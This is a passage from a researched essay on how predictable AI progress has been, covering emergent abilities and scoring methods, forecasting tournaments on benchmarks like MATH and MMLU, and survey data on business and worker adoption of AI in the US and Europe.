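As with AlexNet, the size of that improvement depends on whether it is measured by successes or failures. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the failure rate fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The index has no scores from before October 2025, so it shows no earlier trend. But if the best agents of 2025 completed one project in forty, GPT-4 in 2023 would presumably have completed almost none. A freelancer who judged AI only by whether it could deliver a finished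 project would have noticed no jump in 2023 and a very large one in 2026.

Fable 5.2 is also at the top of the Epoch index, along with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

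## Whether the new abilities could have been predicted

GPT-4 arrived within about a year of when the earlier trends on the Epoch index and METR's time horizons would have put it, yet it astonished many people who followed AI closely. A real step change should surprise even people who extrapolate carefully. We can test whether the advances of 2022 and 2023 were that surprising by checking whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, with no hint of them in smaller models, and by comparing the results with forecasts written down beforehand.

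### Abilities that appear past a certain size

Scaling laws predict a model's average error in guessing the next token, but users care about particular tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores for such an ability stay at the level of random guessing up to some critical model size, then rise well above that level. Extrapolating from the flat scores would predict no improvement, so on this definition nobody could forecast the ability from smaller models.

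One of their charts covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Two families of models score close to zero while their training computation grows by several orders of magnitude. Scores then jump at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google family of conversational models. A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reports that on three-digit addition alone, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

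Experts were also misled by GPT-3's results on a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Even the full-size model did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without such a redesign. Wei and colleagues concluded that the tasks models still fail are the best candidates for future surprises.

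### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. According to Quanta Magazine, Koyejo credited Schaeffer, his graduate student, with noticing that a model's performance seemed to change with how people measured it.

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets credit with probability p^10.

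| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the whole-answer score from about 11% to 60%. Raising accuracy per step from 50% to 65% raises the score only from 0.1% to 1.3%, which would be hard to see on most charts.

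Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the scaling laws. If a model's loss on a token is L, the probability it gives to the right token is e^(−L), so the probability of getting n tokens right in a row is roughly e^(−nL). The loss falls smoothly as models grow, but the score for a long answer rises sharply once L is small enough. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which they admit isn't true, but its curves look much like the published ones.

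The same arithmetic can be applied to the three-digit addition scores. If a correct sum needs three correct digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. From 6 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points for each doubling in size. From 13 to 175 billion, the gain slows to about 13 points per doubling, even though the share of correct sums jumps from 8% to 80%. These estimates are rough because many sums have four digits and models don't always handle digits one at a time.

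Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the marking, counting how many tokens of each answer were wrong. The jumps became smooth slopes. They also pointed to two further causes:

- **Short tests.** A model that gets 0.1% of sums right will score exactly zero on a 200-question test about 82% of the time. When they added more questions, every model in the family did better than chance.
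- **Few models.** OpenAI then offered four sizes, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next, so nobody could observe what happened in between.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, both of which are all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by scoring them harshly.

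Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement look like emergence, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was already improving while the score stayed flat. But they added that this did not predict the model size at which the score would rise sharply.

Users often need an answer that is entirely correct. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong, but it is out by 7,000, which makes the answer useless for bookkeeping. Usefulness can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves gradually. A forecaster could have predicted the jump, but only by measuring accuracy per step and knowing how many steps the job requires.

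Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss and its pass rate on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Both predictions were close. OpenAI also described a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI could thus predict some of GPT-4's abilities, but people outside the company had far less information to base predictions on.

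### Jumps that survive smoother marking

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. The researchers trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two broad exams and two sets of school mathematics problems, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

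On the exams, Du and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the turning point stayed at the same loss. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues explain why this isn't evidence of knowledge.

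On the exams, the early improvement in Brier score came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and it never brought the score below 0.75. A model that picks one of four options at random, giving it 70% and each of the others 10%, has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it instead gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the right answer.

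Berti and colleagues make other criticisms of the "mirage" argument. Some of the smooth charts use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks modest. The test for emergence on BIG-Bench was also strict. It divides the total gain in score by the typical gain between neighbouring models, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only above 100. Models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count, because their result would be 8.5. Scores on a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, also jump even with partial credit.

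Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. This leaves some room for prediction, because scaling laws can forecast loss. But nobody could have forecast the loss threshold of 2.2 before some model crossed it. The number also does not carry over to other companies' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

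### The part that luck plays

Since 2025, researchers have shifted the argument by training the same model many times. Most charts of emergence show one model at each size, since training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The task was to add numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to do this and one that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

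Suppose a model's chance of gaining an ability in training is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90% at four increasing sizes. If a laboratory trains one model at each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a sudden jump on a chart. A second laboratory could follow the same recipe and find the jump at a different size. Each model either has the ability or lacks it, so the jump isn't an illusion created by scoring, but the size at which it appears depends partly on chance.

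Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups in a real language model with 500 million parameters. They made 80 copies of the model, scrambled the last layer of each one differently, and retrained the copies on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies never learned to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while others scored 25% or more. The split remained when they measured the loss instead of counting right answers. A model three times the size had no such split, and all 80 copies did about as well as chance or better.

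*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model gains some abilities suddenly when it learns to focus on a few relevant parts of the text. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten differently initialised versions at each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all models with at least 160 million parameters did. The ability appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, though earlier on average in larger models.

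The ability appeared at the same time as a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens matter for predicting the next one. When the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads from just after the ability appeared into the version saved just before, the earlier version could do most of the task. If a model has to learn the right pattern before it can make any progress, one would expect a sudden gain.

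In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when particular abilities would appear in individual small models by watching for internal signs that precede them. He tested for false alarms on 33 models in which he had blocked the ability. The training loss ranked the models as well as the internal signs did, but it typically gave only 50 training steps' notice, which he calls "a nowcast, not a forecast". The method only works for abilities whose internal warning signs researchers already know, and Howe doesn't claim that it works on the largest models.

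Sun and Wang's study of several thousand open models seems to contradict this. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang found gradual, often wavy, curves on all twelve benchmarks, and no sharp jumps. But if each developer's models jump at a different size, the average over thousands of them will be smooth, so both results can be right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the rest come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

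Nobody can afford to train a model the size of GPT-4 eighty times, so this research can't establish how much of GPT-4's improvement was luck. It does support Wei and colleagues on particular abilities, because an outsider who had only published scores from smaller models could easily have failed to predict them. But broad averages partly smooth out such jumps, because different abilities arrive at different times.

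### The forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would have on four benchmarks each June until 2025. Steinhardt's group had just released one of the benchmarks, MATH, which consists of mathematics contest problems that are not multiple choice. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%, and the group had warned that accuracy was rising so slowly with model size that larger models alone were unlikely to solve it.

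| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had not expected MATH to reach 52% until June 2025, so progress came about three years earlier than they had forecast. Steinhardt had also paid a group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026. They saw roughly a three-in-four chance that the record would still be lower than the level reached in 2022.

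The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day of the contest's deadline. Steinhardt puts the previous record at about 7%, so if the contest had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite it as an example of excessive optimism about AI.

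Few groups had worked on MATH before Minerva, and Christiano had allowed for sudden jumps in neglected areas, but it is still hard to excuse the forecasters entirely. Steinhardt acknowledged that the payments were small, about $20 per person per question, and that Hypermind limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But the better-paid group, which didn't have that limit, was also surprised.

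Some forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, a little below his middle estimate (41st percentile), and the MMLU record was somewhat above his middle estimate (66th percentile). The community on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did slightly better than he did.

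GPT-4, which many people remember as the great leap, set that MMLU record with 86.4%. The score was well within the range that an informed forecaster had published eight months before the model's release. This is some of the best evidence against a step change in March 2023, though it covers only one exam-style benchmark.

Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out at the time that just combining the known methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74.2%. But his own estimate of the benefit of bigger models did not allow for the additional text that developers would train them on.

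A commenter on Steinhardt's article said they had stayed out of the MMLU forecasting question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. Such forecasts are partly about when a company will publish, and outsiders may be surprised by a result that insiders already knew.

### The 2022 tournament and the mathematics olympiad

A larger test began in the summer of 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict threats to humanity and related trends. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

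| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Level reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions were closely related, since the same improvements in language models raise all four scores, so it is fairer to count the forecasts as one large mistake than as four. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' numbers would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' numbers about 1 in 500. Steinhardt found that the superforecasters' first estimates for MATH had not accounted for Minerva. They had put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already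 scored 50%.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

The institute also compared people's answers in the tournament with a rule that simply extended each current trend, and individual forecasters failed to beat it. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such rules, so the comparison isn't specific to AI. But it does mean that a forecaster's surprise is weak evidence of a break in the trend, because the forecaster may just have expected a fast trend to slow down.

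The surprises were not concentrated in 2022 and 2023. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. The contest gives school students nine hours over two days to solve the problems. In late 2021, Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it above 16%. Both thought it unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by only about two to one.

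Both systems were reasoning models, a type that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and that produced a faster rise on the Epoch index. Even a perfect extrapolation from the progress of 2020 to 2023 could not have included them. The olympiad result may therefore be a sign of a step change, but one that came after the period most people have in mind.

AI has gone much further in mathematics since then. Olympiad problems have known solutions, which a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. Claude helped to prove it in November 2026, sixteen months after the olympiad result, and Hindustan Times reported that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. Anyone in 2022 who gave olympiad gold by 2025 a 2% chance, and thought the Riemann hypothesis much harder to prove, should have considered a proof by 2026 close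 to impossible.

### When researchers expected human-level machines

AI researchers' long-range forecasts also changed abruptly. AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the summer 2022 survey. In October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, the year was 2047.

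Six years of progress, including GPT-3, had moved the predicted date by one year, and the next fifteen months moved it by thirteen. A step change should produce this kind of surprise among people who knew the field well. But most of them had never published a forecast that could be scored, and they had seen the same graphs of steady improvement as everyone else. Their reaction may reflect how slowly they had updated their views before ChatGPT as much as any change in the technology.

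The answers also depend heavily on wording. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be about the same, but the combined answer for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. That date had also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than either date.

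A newer project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The panel includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. In the first results, described in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast. Wording caused trouble here too, and the institute had to revise its report after readers objected to its presentation of answers to a question about how the panel would later judge AI's progress.

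## How many businesses used AI, and how fast use grew

In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT came out, the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they were using AI.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The Bureau added the question to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers private American employers outside farming. The survey samples about 1.2 million businesses a year, split into six panels of about 200,000. The Bureau contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions about once every twelve weeks and new results can be published every two weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 16% of businesses replied. The Bureau weights the replies to match the country's businesses by state, industry and size.

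The form asked about the previous two weeks: "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It gave examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, and respondents could answer that they didn't know. A second question covered the next six months. In trials, people had the most trouble deciding what counts as AI, so the Bureau linked to a definition. Even so, a firm might overlook AI built into software it buys, or leave out minor uses. Bonney and colleagues therefore read the results as a measure of fairly direct and significant use.

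The share of firms that said they used AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% by the end of February 2024, an increase of 46%.

An earlier Census survey found that 3.2% of firms used AI between 2016 and 2018. In late 2023, the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* described the new results as largely consistent with that. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one left out firms that didn't know whether they used AI. Leaving out those firms gives 6.0% for February 2024, nearly double the earlier figure. Bonney and colleagues still concluded that generative AI had "not yet led to an explosion of AI use" among businesses.

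AI use probably didn't decline, although the share of workers employed by firms that used AI fell from 12.6% in 2016–2018 to an average of 9.4% between September 2023 and February 2024, again leaving out "don't know" answers. The earlier figure covered three years, while the later one covered two weeks at a time. Large firms were also more likely to answer "don't know", since the person filling in the form may not know what other departments use.

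The comparison suggests that small firms drove much of the increase. In the earlier survey, larger firms were more likely to use AI. By early 2024, 5.5% of firms with one to four employees used it, a higher rate than in any other size group except firms with 250 or more employees (7.2%). Bonney and colleagues suggest that language models suit very small firms because they are cheap and help a few people do many jobs. The step-change view also predicts fast uptake in firms where one person can decide to try the tool.

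Most firms saw no use for AI. Of those that didn't expect to use it in the next six months, 81% said it didn't apply to their business. Bonney and colleagues mention barbers, nail salons and dry cleaners, and small businesses like these make up a large share of America's more than six million firms.

### From 4% to 25%

The early growth soon slowed. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that the Census rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. The rate in September 2024 must therefore have been about 5.7%, barely higher than in February 2024 and well below the 6.6% firms had forecast for that autumn.

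Growth then sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around late August 2024. Poleg estimated this in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* by fitting two connected lines to the series, and calls the date exploratory because software chose it to fit the data. The change came a few months after the bend that Epoch AI found in its capability index, but both dates are too uncertain to show that better models caused the increase in use.

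In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in "any of its business functions". A plumber who used ChatGPT only to write advertisements should have answered no to the old question but could answer yes to the new one. The reported rate rose from about 10% to 17%, though actual use had hardly changed.

| Date | What the Bureau asked about | Firms answering yes |
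|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| February 2024 | The same | 5.4% |
| September 2025 | The same | 10% |
| Mid-November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | The same | 19.5% |
| Early October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The figures from November 2025 onwards come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census data that the consultancy Kent Applied keeps updated. The wording in the last row follows a presidential order. The Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and reminds respondents that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name seems to have made little difference, as the rate was 24.2% in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second.

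Whether adoption is speeding up depends on how we measure growth. On the broader question, the rate of AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. That is about 8 percentage points a year, twice the pace of the year to September 2025. But proportional growth was about 49% a year, slower than the earlier 68%. Both comparisons are inexact because the two questions measure different things.

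The series also shows that a few months of data can mislead. In September 2025, Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of the Census data in which AI use at large companies appeared to be falling. Willison updated the chart in November 2026. AI use at firms with 250 or more employees had risen from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October, and both figures come from the new question.

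Firms have become better at forecasting their own AI use. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' expected use with the use they reported six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 about 21% did.

### Why other surveys gave much higher figures

Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed 16 surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to about 40%. The surveys that had run long enough to measure growth all showed that use was rising rapidly.

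Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. Imagine a town with nine shops, each with five employees, and one bank with 955. Nobody in the shops uses AI, and 300 people at the bank do. Researchers could correctly report any of these figures:

- **10% of firms use AI.** This is firm-weighted adoption, in which the bank counts the same as a shop.
- **96% of workers have an employer that uses AI.** This is employment-weighted adoption, in which each firm counts in proportion to its staff.
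- **30% of workers use AI.** This requires asking the workers themselves.

The American figures for late 2025 also seem to conflict. The Census Bureau reported that 18% of firms used AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveys senior executives, estimated that 78% of workers had an employer that did. To check whether both can be right, the table applies the shares of firms and workers that Allen gives for each size class to 1,000 firms and 1,000 workers. The numbers of firms using AI are invented to match the two results.

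| Employees | Firms | Firms using AI | Workers | Workers whose employer uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 950 | 130 | 266 | 45 |
| 50–99 | 26 | 26 | 76 | 76 |
| 100–249 | 15 | 15 | 97 | 97 |
| 250 or more | 9 | 9 | 562 | 562 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **180 (18%)** | **1,000** | **780 (78%)** |

(The worker column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.) Nine firms in a thousand employ more than half of all workers, so whether those nine use AI has little effect on the percentage of firms that use AI but largely determines the percentage of workers employed by such firms.

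The two results are therefore compatible in principle, but only if nearly every large firm uses AI. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, which covers December 2025 to May 2026, only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees said they did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used one set of Census replies to calculate that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by employment. Weighting by employment thus closes only about a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%.

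The rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. An executive may know about projects that an accounts clerk doesn't, and in late 2025 about a tenth of the Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Allen suggests that executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Both surveys also depend on who chooses to reply. The Census response rate had fallen to around 10% by the winter of 2025–26, and although the Bureau corrects for firm size, industry and location, it can't fully correct for AI users being more or less willing to answer than other firms.

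People also disagree about whether a firm uses AI when only its employees do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports, from the same Census data, that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms said the business itself used it. Some of the 23% hadn't formally adopted AI.

Estimates of AI use can depend above all on who is surveyed. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its training programme for small businesses in August 2026. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% said they used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Census rate for all firms, most of them small, was about 23% that month. Owners who apply for a business course run by an investment bank are unlikely to be typical.

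#### McKinsey and Eurostat

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, whose online survey found that 20% of respondents' organisations used AI in 2017, 58% in 2019 and 50% in 2022. From 2020 to 2022, an organisation counted as an adopter if it used AI in at least one function, such as marketing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* described adoption as having levelled off between 50% and 60%. One of the firm's analysts, Michael Chui, suggested that companies were realising how much they would have to reorganise to use AI well.

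In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, 55% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organizations used AI. Bonney and colleagues examined that survey to find out why its figure was so much higher than their own. It had about 1,700 respondents worldwide, of whom 392 were in North America. About 15% of respondents worked in technology, media and telecommunications, a sector that employs under 3% of American workers, and none appeared to work in construction. McKinsey adjusted for the size of each country's economy, but this doesn't correct for the excess of respondents from technology companies.

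Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. It counts a firm as using AI if the firm uses, for any purpose, at least one of a list of specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation. The share of firms using AI was 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (2025).

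| | Whom the figure covers | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms of any size with employees | – | 3.7% (September) | 5.4% (February) | 10% (September), 17.3% (November, new question) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | – | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20% |
| McKinsey | Employers of the people who answered its online survey | 50% | 55% | 78% | 88% |

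McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that business use of AI rose ten points between 2024 and 2025, to 88%. Although the three sets of figures differ in level by up to a factor of fifteen, none shows a big jump in business use in 2023, and all three rise quickly afterwards.

The European figures look higher than the American ones, although surveys of workers find the opposite. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the higher European figures to the old Census question, which asked about AI use in production. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. On average, the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. Applying that ratio to the 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025, the paper predicted that about 34%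 used it for some purpose.

They present the jump in November 2025 as confirmation, and it does show that the wording mattered. But the new rate was 17%, half of what they had predicted. By their own calculation, the 10% rate just before the change implied 45%. They suggest that respondents remember more uses when they see a list of technologies than when they answer one general question. That may well account for much of the difference, but it leaves the true American rate unclear. It is also a reason for caution about their conclusion that the gap between firms' and workers' use was "mostly illusory".

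### How fast people took up ChatGPT

Individuals took up generative AI much faster than firms did. Bonney and colleagues cite press reports that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. It reached 100 million after about two months, so the number of users doubled roughly every eight days in between. Growth then slowed. They cite an estimate of about 180 million users in March 2024, less than one further doubling in over a year.

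User counts like these are rough and show little about how people use their accounts. Bick, Blandin and Deming therefore surveyed American adults about generative AI from August 2024 onwards, and compared the results with the spread of personal computers and the internet. In their first survey, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 28% of workers used generative AI on the job, according to CFO Dive. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) summarise the comparison in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, writing that generative AI reached in two years a level of use that the internet took around five years to reach. Anthropic sells AI, so its researchers have an interest in the subject, but the comparison comes from independent economists.

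The result depends partly on the start date chosen. Starting with ChatGPT leaves out people who had been using GitHub Copilot since June 2021. But even with that earlier start date, generative AI would still be ahead of the internet, because the August 2024 survey came just over three years later.

Differences in cost and convenience are a better reason to discount the comparison. A household that wanted the internet in the 1990s needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a phone or computer with a connection, so it spread quickly partly because the internet already had. Social media is a closer match because it also ran on equipment that people already owned. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, notes that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010. Generative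 AI reached about 40% of adults in under two years, so it still spread faster, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with computers suggests.

Between August 2024 and November 2025, the use of generative AI at work grew more than three times as fast as the use of computers at work did between 1984 and 1997. Goldschlag cites Census figures showing that 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984 and 49.8% in 1997, an average gain of 1.9 percentage points a year. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), using the Bick, Blandin and Deming series, reports that the use of generative AI at work rose from 33% to 41%, or about 6.4 points a year. (The 33% is higher than the 28% in the survey's first published results.) Companies had also used computers for decades before 1984, whereas ChatGPT was less than two years old in August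 2024.

By this standard, business adoption was also fast. Goldschlag points out that the first industrial robot went into a factory in 1961, and sixty years later only 12% of American manufacturing sites had one. The Census rate for AI, on the broader question, passed 12% within three years of ChatGPT's release. However, buying a robot is a much bigger commitment than asking a chatbot to write an advertisement, which can be enough for a firm to count as an AI user.

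### Trying a tool and relying on it

Most of these figures count a worker who opened ChatGPT once last month the same as a programmer who uses it all day. In 1984, an employee with a computer on the desk usually had one because the employer had paid for it and expected results. A worker can try a free chatbot without any such commitment from an employer, so the same percentage of users reflects less business commitment to AI than it did to computers.

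The American survey of individuals asks how often people use generative AI at work. Allen gives the November 2025 figures and the change over the previous year, and the 2024 column is calculated from these.

| Use of generative AI at work | November 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| At least once in the previous week | 26.3% | 35.2% |
| Every day in the previous week | 9.1% | 12% |

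Most users come back every week, which suggests that people generally keep using the tool after trying it. But fewer than a third use it every day, and that proportion was the same in both years. Use therefore spread to more people without becoming noticeably more frequent. A Gallup poll in mid-2025 found even less daily use, at 8% of workers.

The pattern in Korea was similar, but rates of use were higher. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. Of these, 63.5% had ever used generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Whether most Korean workers used AI at work therefore depends on the period the question covers.

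Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

Inside firms, use tends to be narrow. The winter 2025–26 Census survey listed 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer (Bonney et al., 2026). In the 2025 McKinsey survey, which had the highest adoption rate of all the surveys, only 7% of respondents said that their organisations had fully scaled AI. The first Census supplement, in winter 2023–24, found that half of the firms using AI had changed nothing else to do so, and that about one in seven expected not to be using it six months later.

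These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having access to a technology and reorganising work around it. They count less against the step-change view than they may seem to, because its supporters expected large companies to need a year or two for their first real products. By October 2026 that time had passed, and about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from around 30% in February. Large companies were adopting AI, but they were far from finished.

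Frequency and hours of use are imperfect measures of reliance. A lawyer who uses AI once a month to search ten thousand documents may depend on it more than a colleague who has it correct the grammar of every email. Hours are also becoming harder to interpret as AI agents take on longer tasks. A programmer who spends five minutes giving an agent a day's work and half an hour checking the result could report using AI for 35 minutes.

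## What AI was used for in different industries

Programmers could hand a day's work to an AI agent because they already worked on computers, but builders and farmers could not. The gap in AI use between industries was wide from the start. Between September 2023 and February 2024, 18.1% of American firms in the information sector, which includes software publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies, told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 1.4% in each of construction and agriculture. Professional and technical services ranked second, education third at 9.1%, and finance and insurance sixth at 6.9%, according to Bonney and colleagues.

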